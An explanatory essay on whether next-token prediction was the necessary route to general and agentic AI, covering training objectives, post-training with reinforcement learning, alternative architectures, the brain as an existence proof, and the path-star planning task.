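# Alternatives to next-token prediction as a route to general and agentic AI

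## What is next-token prediction, and what counts as an alternative?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes these weights little by little until the function does what its developers want.

The developers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each began by training a network to predict how existing text continues. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives the amount of text as more than 10 trillion tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. The developers then trained their networks further to answer questions, follow instructions and, more recently, work as an agent, which is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and observing their results.

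Some researchers think next-token prediction was a poor place to begin. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, blame it for weak long-term planning, accumulating errors and wasted computation, and sort the alternatives into five families. Part of the dispute is about terminology, because "next-token prediction" can mean a way of training a model or a way of generating output from it, and some proposed alternatives change neither.

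### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Before training, a program cuts the text into tokens. The usual method, byte-pair encoding, merges frequent sequences of characters, so a common word becomes one token and a rare word becomes several. The model receives the tokens and not the letters inside them, which is why earlier models had trouble counting the r's in "strawberry".

Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The chain rule of probability turns these single predictions into a probability for a whole text:

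p(x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

This identity holds for any distribution over sequences. A powerful enough next-token predictor could therefore represent any way of producing text, including text planned backwards from the last line. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this argument the most tempting defence of the method. It does not establish that training will find such a predictor.

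Suppose a text has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1 when each one's turn came. The joint probability is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.01. Products of thousands of small numbers are awkward to handle, so developers take the negative logarithm of each probability and add them up, which gives the cross-entropy loss:

0.693 + 1.386 + 0.223 + 2.303 = 4.605 nats

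A nat is the unit used with the natural logarithm, and 4.605 is −ln 0.01. Half of the loss comes from the last token, which the model gave a probability of only 0.1. A change to the weights that raised this probability to 0.2 would reduce the loss by 0.693, to 3.912. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats this kind of adjustment across the whole body of text. Reported losses are usually averages per token. Here the average is about 1.15 nats, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens.

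### Training on the true text, generating from the model's own

When the model predicts the fourth token during training, it receives the true first three, even if it would have predicted different ones. Researchers call this teacher forcing. When the model generates text in use, there is no true text to supply, so a program draws one token from the model's probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This process is called autoregressive because each token depends on the ones the model has already produced.

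Bachmann and Nagarajan insist on distinguishing teacher forcing from autoregressive generation because they invite different criticisms. The worry that small errors accumulate over a long output concerns autoregressive generation, and it assumes that the model has learned to predict each single token well. Bachmann and Nagarajan worry that teacher forcing can prevent a model from learning to do so in the first place. The mismatch between teacher forcing and autoregressive generation is commonly called *exposure bias*, and *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) lists it among the problems with teacher forcing.

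Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token, can miss the most likely sequence. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while token B has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding picks A and produces a sequence with probability 0.30, even though the sequence starting with B has probability 0.36. Wyatt and colleagues write that the chain rule "can break down" for this reason, but the chain rule still holds, and the error comes from the greedy choice. A program that compares several continuations can avoid this error without any change to the model.

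### What a transformer does with its context

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention step, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feedforward step, which processes each position separately. In the attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each position. It then compares each position's query with the keys of that position and all earlier ones, and mixes their values, weighting each value by how well its key matches the query. This lets the vector for "it" take in information about the noun that "it" stands for. The network computes probabilities for the next token from the final vector at the last position.

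Each prediction uses only the tokens before it, so a model can predict the token at every position in a passage in a single pass if it has the whole passage. Teacher forcing makes this possible in training by supplying all the true tokens in advance. During generation, the model must produce each token before it can predict the next one.

The same restriction lets the system store the keys and values of earlier tokens and reuse them at each step, because they do not change as the text grows. This store is called the KV cache, and the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka counts it among the most important techniques for running such models efficiently. Wyatt and colleagues describe each generation step as a full pass over all the previous tokens, which overstates the computation in any system that has a cache. However, the cache takes more memory as the text gets longer, and the system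 must still compare every new token with all the stored ones, so text ten times as long requires about a hundred times as many comparisons in total.

The difference between the cache and the weights also matters for learning on the job. What a user tells the model goes into the context and the cache but doesn't change the weights, so it is lost when the context and cache are cleared.

### From text predictor to assistant to agent

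A base model, which has only been through pretraining, continues text and does little else. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It continued the sentence with an invented remark about a president who resigned under fire. Piper concedes that GPT-2 is very weak. A large base model would often produce the right name if the prompt looked like a quiz, but the user would have to write it that way.

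Developers therefore continue with post-training. Some add a "midtraining" stage first, and *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) gives an open recipe for one aimed at agents. Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers. This step changes the training text, but the loss is still next-token cross-entropy, as fancunwei95's essay *The Mathematics of Teaching Machines to Think* points out.

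Reinforcement learning (RL) changes the objective. The model produces a whole answer, something scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the first widely used version, the score came from human preferences. In OpenAI's InstructGPT study, raters preferred a model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights) trained this way to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. Lecture slides from UT Austin include the fair caveat that this result concerns helpfulness on one set of prompts, not general capability.

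The next version replaced the rater with an automatic check, such as a known answer to a maths problem or a suite of tests for a program. The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says this became the major new stage of training in 2025, and that models trained this way developed strategies that look like reasoning. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) dates the start of that period to OpenAI's o1, a model that wrote out long reasoning before it answered.

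An agent also needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop to act in. Raschka outlines the loop for a model that operates a computer. The harness sends a screenshot, the model outputs a mouse or keyboard action, and the harness carries it out and sends a new screenshot. This repeats until the task succeeds or fails, and during training that outcome determines the reward.

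*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) gives the arithmetic for a small case, an open model with 4 billion parameters that learned to control a robot by writing Python code. In each round of training the researchers drew 16 tasks and let the model attempt each one 8 times, 128 episodes in all. They scored each episode against the other seven attempts at the same task. If two of the eight succeed with a reward of 1 and six fail with 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. In the usual form of the method each success then gets an "advantage" of 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. That single number applies to every token the model generated in the episode, reasoning and code alike. Apart from a limit on how far one update may go, training raises

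advantage × [ln p(y₁) + ln p(y₂ | y₁) + …]

where the y's are the model's own tokens and each probability also depends on the prompt and the tool results so far. Set the advantage to 1 and put a human author's tokens in place of the model's, and the formula turns back into next-token training. So the two objectives are close relatives as mathematics. They differ in whose tokens the model learns from, and in whether anything judges the outcome.

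### "It only predicts the next token"

The phrase "next-token prediction" accurately describes pretraining. It also fits the output of a finished system, which still generates one token at a time from a list of probabilities. But RL changes what those probabilities mean. In a base model, a probability of 0.1 is an estimate of how often a writer would continue with that token, and the estimate can be right or wrong. After RL, it is closer to the chance that the system takes a certain action, and there is no writer whose next word it could match.

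One of Piper's readers objected that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution and that almost all the information in the model comes from pretraining. This is probably right about information, which is a good reason to doubt the claim in The Argument that almost all the intelligent behaviour comes from the work done after pretraining. The robot model learned from only 45 task instances, which can hardly have taught it Python or what a drawer is. But a small change can matter a great deal if it determines when the model uses what it knows, whether it checks its work and whether it keeps going after a failure. Tsilivis et al. (2026), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, give a toy example of how RL depends on what is already in the training data. They prove that simple linear models can efficiently learn the parity of a string of bits (whether the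 number of ones is odd) from next-token training followed by RL, provided that long worked demonstrations are not vanishingly rare in the training data.

The companies' own accounts are consistent with the training stages contributing jointly to the models' abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September 2026 flagship, credits pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL) and alignment work together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributes the model's ability to reason before answering to RL. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has a single sentence on the post-training that made the model an assistant. None of these descriptions specifies how much compute each stage used or how much each contributed to the resulting abilities.

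A separate objection to the phrase applies even to base models. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), argues that the phrase confuses the process that shaped a system with how the system works, like saying that people doing arithmetic are only trying to reproduce. He cites Anthropic's research on how its model Claude predicts line breaks, which found that the model represents its position in the line as a curve in a six-dimensional space and compares quantities by rotating such curves. Boris the Brave (2026), in *Next Token Prediction is a Misleading Term*, prefers Anthropic's work on rhyme, which found that a model prepared the rhyming word before it wrote the line. These findings concern narrow behaviours, and planning one line of verse is much simpler than planning a month of work, but they refute the idea that a system trained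 on the next token cannot compute anything beyond it.

### Four choices

Anyone who builds such a system makes at least four choices: the objective, which is the quantity that training minimises or maximises; the network, which is the structure of the computation; the order in which the system generates its output; and whether learning happens only before deployment or also during use. Complaints about next-token prediction may concern any of these. The complaint that models do not learn to plan is mostly about the objective. Complaints about compounding errors concern the order of generation, those about the computation needed for long contexts concern the network, and those about the inability to learn on the job concern when learning happens.

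The table places seven proposals by the choices that each one changes, in its typical form.

| Proposal | Objective | Network | Order of output | When learning happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-token prediction | Changed: several future tokens from one position | Extra output heads on a shared trunk | Can stay the same, or several tokens per step | Unchanged |
| Diffusion language model | Changed: restore masked or corrupted tokens | Usually a transformer in which positions also see later text | Changed: many positions at once, over several passes | Unchanged |
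| JEPA (joint-embedding predictive architecture) | Changed: predict an abstract representation of missing data | Encoders plus a predictor | Changed: produces representations, not text | Unchanged |
| RL from scratch | Changed: reward, with no text prediction first | Any | Actions, one after another | Before use, and in some proposals during it |
| State-space model | Unchanged | Changed: a state of fixed size instead of a growing KV cache | Unchanged | Unchanged |
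| Looped network | Unchanged | Changed: the same blocks applied several times | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Test-time training | Often unchanged | Sometimes special layers | Unchanged | Changed: some weights keep changing during use |

State-space models and looped networks cause the most confusion. Wyatt and colleagues group Mamba, the best-known state-space model, with JEPA as "non-transformer architectures" and hold that the whole family sidesteps next-token prediction. That is fair for JEPA, but a Mamba language model ordinarily trains on the next token and generates one token at a time, just as a transformer does. Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a transformer and a Mamba model with teacher forcing on the same small planning task, and both failed, so the choice of network did not explain the failure, at least in that case. Looping also leaves the training objective unchanged. Fortune (2026)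 reported that OpenAI had used looping in part of GPT-6 Astra. Raschka thinks this is highly likely but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. If the report is true, Astra has an unusual network but is still just as much a next-token model.

A system can also combine these choices. NVIDIA built Nemotron 3 Super, a model for agents, from a mixture of Mamba and transformer layers, and a diffusion model can go through RL after its pretraining. This makes comparisons harder to interpret. A JEPA that did better than a transformer language model on some task would differ from it in objective, network and output, so nobody could tell from the score alone which difference was responsible.

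## Was next-token prediction the only practical route?

Virtually all production language models are autoregressive, as *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes, and people read very different things into this. Arguments about whether the field had a choice usually mix three claims:

- Some other route to general intelligence exists.
- Researchers could have built systems as capable as today's by another route, with similar effort.
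- Another route would be cheaper from here, now that companies have their models, chips and data.

The human brain shows that another route to general intelligence exists, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone could have taken one in 2018. How many resources an alternative would need from now on is a separate question. An algorithm that nobody could have found in 2018 might still need few resources in 2028, and only measurements on working systems can show whether it does.

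### Why the method won

Next-token prediction had several practical advantages, and they counted against different rivals.

Supervised learning, the usual approach of the early 2010s, needed people to label every example. In next-token prediction, the text already contains the answer, so anyone with a large crawl of the web had trillions of training examples without labeling any. Masked prediction, in which a program hides some tokens and the network fills them in, has the same advantage. Google trained BERT (2018) this way.

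Next-token training also gives feedback on every token, so a passage of 1,000 tokens provides about 1,000 training signals. A BERT-style model gets feedback only on the roughly 15% of tokens that are hidden. Reinforcement learning gives even less feedback, with a single number for a whole episode.

Training is also fast because teacher forcing lets a transformer process a passage in a single pass, which suits graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations in parallel. The recurrent networks that were popular before 2017 had to process a passage one word at a time. The speed comes at least as much from the transformer as from the next-token objective.

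Finally, text works as a common interface. Translation, arithmetic, programming and operating a web browser all become the same task when written as text to continue. BERT was awkward to use this way because its network can only output as many tokens as it receives.

### The 2022 comparison of objectives

None of this shows how much worse the alternatives were. The best early test was *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* (Wang, Roberts and colleagues, 2022), which compared three transformer designs. In a causal decoder, the GPT design, each position uses information only from earlier positions. A non-causal decoder also lets positions inside the prompt use information from later positions in the prompt. An encoder-decoder, the original 2017 transformer design, processes the input with one stack of blocks and generates the output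 with another.

Wang and colleagues trained every model on 168 billion tokens of web text. To keep compute roughly equal, they gave the encoder-decoders 11 billion parameters and the decoders 4.8 billion, because each half of an encoder-decoder processes only its own part of the sequence. Some objectives compute the loss on fewer of the training tokens than others. Wang and colleagues did not correct for this, because they considered it a real disadvantage of those objectives. The table gives average accuracy across about 30 tasks, measured straight after pretraining and with no examples in the prompt.

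| Network | Objective | Share of tokens in the loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | Next token throughout | 100% | 44.2% |
| Non-causal decoder | Next token after a random prefix | 50% on average | 43.5% |
| Encoder-decoder | Next token after a random prefix | 50% on average | 39.9% |
| Random guessing | | | 32.9% |

On a second set of tasks, all three models scored close to chance.

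Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 13 billion tokens of varied tasks written as prompts, and the ranking reversed. The best model was now an encoder-decoder pretrained to restore short hidden spans of text. Only 18% of its pretraining tokens had contributed to its loss, or about 31 billion, compared with 168 billion for the causal decoder.

The same study also tested switching objectives after training. It took a causal decoder that had finished next-token training, let each position attend to tokens in both directions, and continued with masked training. This took 30% of the tokens needed to train the same masked model from scratch. Switching from masked to next-token training took 63% of the tokens needed from scratch. A developer could therefore get both a good text generator and a good task model with about 1.3 times the training needed for one, so choosing next-token prediction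 first did not rule out masked training later.

The field mostly acted on the result from before fine-tuning. *BLOOM* (2022), the report on an open model with 176 billion parameters, cites that result in support of the causal decoder and adds that every leading model above 100 billion parameters already used that design. Wang and colleagues warned that their fine-tuned encoder-decoder might not suit open-ended writing, which is central to the work of chatbots and agents. The reversed ranking after fine-tuning may therefore be less relevant to today's assistants than it seems, even though they all go through post-training.

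In *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (2025), Zhang, Cheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind attribute the shift to decoder-only models mostly to the success of the GPT models, not to any failure of encoder-decoders. They trained both designs with modern components, at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters, on about 1.6 trillion tokens. The decoder-only models reached a lower loss for the same compute at nearly every budget. After instruction tuning, the encoder-decoders matched or beat them on many tasks and needed considerably less compute to run.

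So the choice of design was partly an accident, and the field probably lost little by it. But the alternatives were similar to the design that was chosen. Both of Zhang and colleagues' designs predicted the next token, and even the masked models in the 2022 study wrote out the hidden spans one token at a time. The results support the claim that researchers could have used a similar method, but they aren't evidence about very different ones, such as reinforcement learning with no text at all.

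### The brain as an existence proof

The brain is the usual evidence for a distant route. Estimates of its power use range from about 12 watts in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* to about 20 in *The Natural Science Underlying Big History*. At 20 watts, a brain uses about 3.2 megawatt-hours in 18 years. The supercomputer Frontier, which draws 21 megawatts, uses that much in nine minutes.

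A child also learns from far less language than a language model does. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025), which reports on a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, estimates that a child is exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. The recordings in *Growing Up in a Digital World* fit this range. Adults spoke an average of 17,267 words a day around two-year-olds, or about 6.3 million a year, although homes varied from roughly 4,000 to 34,000 a day. *What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* gives a higher estimate of 42 million words in four years, assuming eight hours of speech a day at 3,600 words an hour. The differences among these estimates hardly matter here, because Claude Opus 5's training text, at more than 10 trillion tokens, is very roughly 100,000 times what a twelve-year-old has heard.

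The comparison somewhat overstates the child's advantage. Children see, touch and act as well as listen, and evolution shaped their brains before they heard a word. They also need people to talk with, since studies of hearing children with deaf parents suggest that exposure to speech alone is not enough. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind scientist interviewed in Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, doubts that people are better at learning in general. They may only be better at learning what matters in a human world, which would not help much with tasks such as predicting how a protein folds.

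BabyLM tests whether anyone can close the gap. Since 2023, entrants have trained models on at most 10 million or 100 million words. According to *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, even the most impressive entries at the time it was written could not produce and understand basic questions, which children manage by the age of two. The entrants had an advantage over children, because the rules limited the size of the corpus but not how many times a model could go through it. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) still gives trillions of words as the normal amount for a large model. Children show that much more data-efficient learning is possible, but nobody has shown how to build a system that does it.

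### The hardware lottery

The available machines may favour next-token prediction, which could explain why nobody has shown another practical route. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) introduced that term for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the existing hardware and software, whether or not it is better than other ideas.

Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors of the time were very bad at multiplying large matrices because they exchanged data with memory through one narrow channel. Symbolic AI, which works with hand-written logical rules, ran well on those machines and had convenient programming languages in LISP and Prolog. Neural networks became successful only after researchers started using GPUs, which were designed for graphics. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor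 cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

So an approach can look like a failure for decades and then succeed. Hooker thought specialised AI chips would make such delays worse. Capsule networks, a proposed design for computer vision, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. By her figures, developing a new chip cost $30–80 million and took two to three years, so manufacturers preferred to support methods that already had customers.

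*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the worry to language models, suggesting that chips tuned for transformers could lead researchers to neglect text diffusion. But diffusion language models are usually transformers too, as are many JEPAs, so the same chips train them without difficulty. The hardware lottery therefore seems to explain the neglect of unusual networks better than that of unusual objectives. It applies most strongly to networks that learn as the brain seems to, through local updates while most of the network is idle. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) adds that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common, which creates a market for them.

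Companies have spent years tuning data pipelines, post-training recipes and serving software such as the KV cache for autoregressive models, so any new training objective has to compete with all of that work at once. Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the leading labs will not risk a new approach while more compute keeps improving the old one. If he is right, the lack of a large-scale alternative is weak evidence that the alternatives are bad.

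Before the transformer, Google's DeepMind invested mainly in a rival approach, reinforcement learning. Its AlphaZero (2017) learned chess without human games and beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, but what it learned about chess did not carry over to other fields. DeepMind changed course after OpenAI turned scaled-up transformers into a general product. This is some evidence against the claim that researchers could have reached today's systems by another route with similar effort. It isn't decisive, because nobody ran the reinforcement-learning programme with the compute that language models later received.

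### Byrnes's case for a different algorithm

Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that there is a fairly simple "core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that people are making up for its absence with enormous amounts of compute and engineering.

Byrnes describes the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random. The specification for the brain's algorithm has to fit in the genome, which holds less than a gigabyte. Not much evolution separates people from chimpanzees, yet people invented farming, computers and rockets with the same unmodified brain design, though none of these had much to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that someone will find such an algorithm, and that a single design will then learn new occupations by itself, as people do, without a research project for each one.

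An obvious objection to the idea of an undiscovered alternative is that somebody would have found it by now, given the rewards. Byrnes concedes that such late breakthroughs are rare, but gives a few examples, including wheels on suitcases and the original Bitcoin. Even a short proof can take a very long time to find, and he points out that the Riemann Hypothesis has stayed open despite a million-dollar prize.

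That is a fair answer, but it weakens the argument about the resources required. A small genome limits the length of the recipe but not the difficulty of finding it, and evolution had hundreds of millions of years of animals to experiment on. It also leaves open how much computation the recipe needs to run. Byrnes makes the strongest claim here, guessing that one consumer gaming GPU would be enough to train a system at human level, using 1,000 times less compute than language models did in 2022.

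The guess depends on how much computing the brain does, which nobody knows. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* gives a rough equivalent of at least 10¹⁷ operations a second, by one definition, but warns against taking the comparison with computers literally. A gaming GPU manages about 10¹⁴, so matching one brain by that definition would take about a thousand of them. Byrnes bases his lower figure on his own views about what the brain is computing, and he does not defend it in the post. He makes a strong case that another algorithm exists, but his claim that it would need little computing power rests on an estimate that could easily be off by a factor of a thousand.

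### What prediction can teach

The opposing view is that next-token prediction was a good choice, because predicting data well requires a model of whatever produced it. In his earlier Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander gives the example of meeting a tiger, where knowing that tigers pounce and bite helps you predict what you are about to see and feel. Likewise, you can predict a teacher's next word after "three plus three is" by adding.

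The compression argument makes this more exact. A predictor can be used to compress text, because a token with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. The total cross-entropy loss in bits is therefore about the length of the compressed file. The four-token text with joint probability 0.01 takes about 6.64 bits. Suppose a file lists a million sums of two random three-digit numbers. If a model predicts each total only from how often it occurs, ignoring the numbers being added, the answers take about 10.5 bits each, or 1.3 megabytes in all. If the model can add, they take almost no space. Training to lower the loss therefore rewards learning to add, and by the same logic it rewards learning geography or what a character in a novel wants.

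Training doesn't always find the rule, however, and the evidence from real networks is mixed, as in two experiments that Transformer describes. In 2022, researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, and found a representation of the board inside it. Later researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions for New York. The models predicted the turns almost perfectly, but their implied map of the city contained impossible routes. A model can evidently predict familiar material very well while representing what lies behind it poorly, and the flaws will matter when conditions change, such as when a road is closed.

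The compression argument is a good defence of learning by prediction, but it gives no reason to prefer predicting the next token, because it applies to any method that assigns probabilities to data. The chain rule works in any order, so a model that predicted text backwards, or filled in tokens in a random order, would also be compressing it.

Alexander's distinction between what shaped a system and how it works also affects the comparison with the brain. In his account, evolution gave people a learning algorithm, which then shaped their neurons largely by predicting the next sensation. Neuroscientists call this theory predictive coding, and they still argue about how much of the brain it explains. AI companies correspond to evolution, and next-token prediction corresponds to the learning algorithm. If the theory is right, the brain proves that a different network, learning rule and data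 can work, but not that a system can do without prediction.

Data may be the biggest practical obstacle for any rival to next-token prediction. No alternative has a data source as large, cheap and varied as written text. World models, which predict how a situation will change, need video, ideally filmed from the point of view of someone doing ordinary tasks. Transformer reports that startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry. It also quotes the head of Odyssey, a world-model company, who calls today's systems "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

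### Predictions that language models would stall

Enough time has passed to check some of the sceptics' expectations. In 2020 Hooker wrote that many subfields had reached diminishing returns from extra parameters, noted that GPT-3 had cost an estimated $12 million to train, and compared the effort to building a ladder to the moon. She said she was not ruling out deep networks. But anyone who read her argument as a forecast that scaling would soon stop improving models was wrong.

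Two recent benchmarks show by how much. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the institute Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the benchmark launched in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Between the two scores, Epoch corrected many faulty problems and cut the set from 50 to 43, but these changes can explain only a small part of the rise.

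ARC-AGI-3 is further from textbook material. It puts a system into small interactive environments, all of which people can solve, where it must work out the rules by acting. When the test came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by the ARC Prize Foundation's revised figures. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that Astra scored 62.7% on its standard harness, which is the figure comparable to the March score, and 99.9% on a harness with context-management features that OpenAI had designed. Both Astra scores date from the same day, so the extra 37 points came from the software around the model.

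These results make it hard to maintain that systems built on language models cannot do original mathematics or cope with unfamiliar situations, and "dead end" claims of that kind have failed. Other "dead end" claims have not been refuted, partly because they are about something else. Yann LeCun, who proposes predicting representations instead of tokens, said before leaving Meta in 2025 that nobody would reach human-level AI "just by scaling LLMs". Astra involved more than scaling, since it was also trained with reinforcement learning and needed a special harness to get its best score. Byrnes made a broader claim than LeCun, predicting that language models would never scale to superintelligence, whatever post-training or scaffolding people added. His example of something they would never do was to found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help, which neither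 benchmark comes close to testing.

The scores also don't show that next-token prediction was necessary. Showing that would require other approaches to fail with similar data, compute and years of engineering, and nobody has run that experiment. Astra's success is evidence that next-token prediction can achieve a lot, but very little evidence about what other approaches could achieve.

### What researchers expect now

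Leading researchers disagree less about whether scaling works than about whether it is enough. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale to general AI with some innovation, but gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning until 2026, has raised over $1 billion for a company that aims to do without human data. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the original transformer paper, to study new architectures, according to the publication Transformer. That suggests the lock-in is less complete than Alexander's argument implies, at least for research.

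Alexander has also estimated when a new approach might arrive. His *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that gives something that has lasted t years a t/(t + x) probability of lasting another x. The transformer has led for nine years. Setting 9/(9 + x) to one half gives a median of nine more years, and setting it to three quarters gives a 25% chance of a successor within three. If scaling did stop, he expects the labs to try proposals they already have and resume progress within months, on the same computers. The formula is very sensitive to what counts as a comparable advance. Counting from the reasoning models of 2024, which Alexander lists among the landmarks, would reduce the median to two years.

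## What does next-token training fail to teach?

Some critics argue that next-token training can leave a model unable to learn certain skills, however much data it gets. This is a narrower claim than that next-token prediction is a dead end. The clearest example is the path-star task, the small planning task that both a transformer and a Mamba model failed in Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments.

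### The path-star task

A path-star graph has one central node and several arms, which are chains of nodes that lead outwards and never meet. The model receives the graph's connections in shuffled order, along with the central node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It has to write the path from the centre to the goal.

Suppose there are two arms, 12→40→7→33→58 and 12→91→25→66→3, and the goal is 58. The prompt contains:

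7→33, 12→91, 66→3, 40→7, 25→66, 12→40, 33→58, 91→25; start 12, goal 58

The answer is 12, 40, 7, 33, 58. Working backwards is easy because only one connection leads into each node: 33 comes before 58, 7 before 33, and 40 before 7. Working forwards requires only one choice, the first step from 12 to either 40 or 91. With d arms, a guess at that step is right with probability 1/d.

Teacher forcing makes all the other steps trivial. When the model predicts 33, it has already received the true 7, so it only needs to find the connection that starts with 7 and copy the other end. It doesn't need the goal to do this. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

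Training can remove 97% of the loss without teaching the model to plan. If the model gives equal probability to each of 100 possible node numbers, its loss on the five-token answer is 5 × ln 100, or about 23.0 nats. Once it can copy along an arm but still has to guess between the two first steps, its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

The model could still learn the first step from the remaining 0.69 nats of loss, but this is hard because getting from the goal back to node 40 takes three lookups, and the training signal depends only on whether the final result is right. If the network had ten possible operations at each lookup, there would be 1,000 combinations, and only the correct one would beat guessing. Nodes 33 and 7 could have guided the search, since each is the correct result of one lookup. But the model already predicts them by copying, so they no longer contribute to the loss.

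Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that such a search takes exponential time under certain assumptions. They concede that the assumptions may not hold for path-star, where every lookup is the same operation. A network biased toward repeating one operation would have only ten options to search.

### The experiments

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small GPT and a Mamba model from scratch, along with GPT-2 Large, which was already pretrained. They trained each model on 200,000 graphs and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The table shows how often GPT-2 Large got the complete path right.

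| Arms | Nodes per path | Guessing | Next-token training | Teacherless training | Path written backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With ordinary next-token training, the models did no better than guessing on new graphs. Except on the hardest graphs, they had been trained until they got essentially every training graph right, so they must have memorised the first steps without finding a general rule.

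Two further tests support the explanation. When given a random first node, the models followed its arm to the end at least 96% of the time (again except with 20 arms), whether or not it led to the goal. GPT-2 Large, when trained to predict only the first node, still did no better than chance. So the cheat removes the help that the other steps would have given in learning the first step, rather than interfering with that learning.

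In teacherless training, the input contains copies of one dummy token in place of the true path, so the model must predict every node from the prompt alone. The nodes nearest the goal became accurate first, which suggests that the model learned to work backward from the goal. But the method is harder to train, and it failed completely on the longest paths and the graphs with the most arms. The small GPT solved only the easiest graph, and Mamba solved none.

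This failure differs from the accumulation of errors over a long output, since the small GPT completed even 40-node paths almost perfectly when given the correct first node. On path-star, a program could check whether the path ends at the goal and, if not, have the model generate another, which would take d attempts on average. Bachmann and Nagarajan's conclusion that no wrapper added after training could fix the problem therefore seems too strong for this task. Such a search becomes impractical when a task has many hard decisions and no check until the end, since even ten two-way choices in a row allow 1,024 combinations.

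The paper speculates that the same problem affects stories. A novelist may decide on the ending before writing the conflict that leads to it, while a model trained on the finished book can learn to predict the ending from what came before without learning to plan it. The paper does not test this, and it says it is unclear whether ordinary text generation suffers from the failure.

### How much is the objective to blame?

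Frydenlund (2024) replied in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*. He reproduced the failure with a six-layer transformer and then made the prompt easier to read, running each version eleven times.

First he shuffled only the order of the arms and kept the connections within each arm together. All eleven runs then solved the two-arm task, but only one solved the five-arm task. When he also put the question before the graph, every run succeeded with two to five arms. The order matters because a GPT-style network has to process the whole graph before it has the goal if the question comes last.

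So next-token training can teach the hard first step, at least in an easy version. But keeping the arms in order removes most of the search because, as Frydenlund points out, the model can find the goal in the list and jump back a fixed number of positions. This fits Bachmann and Nagarajan's view that the first step is learnable when it requires few operations. With fully shuffled connections, the GPT-style model failed in every run, even with the question first.

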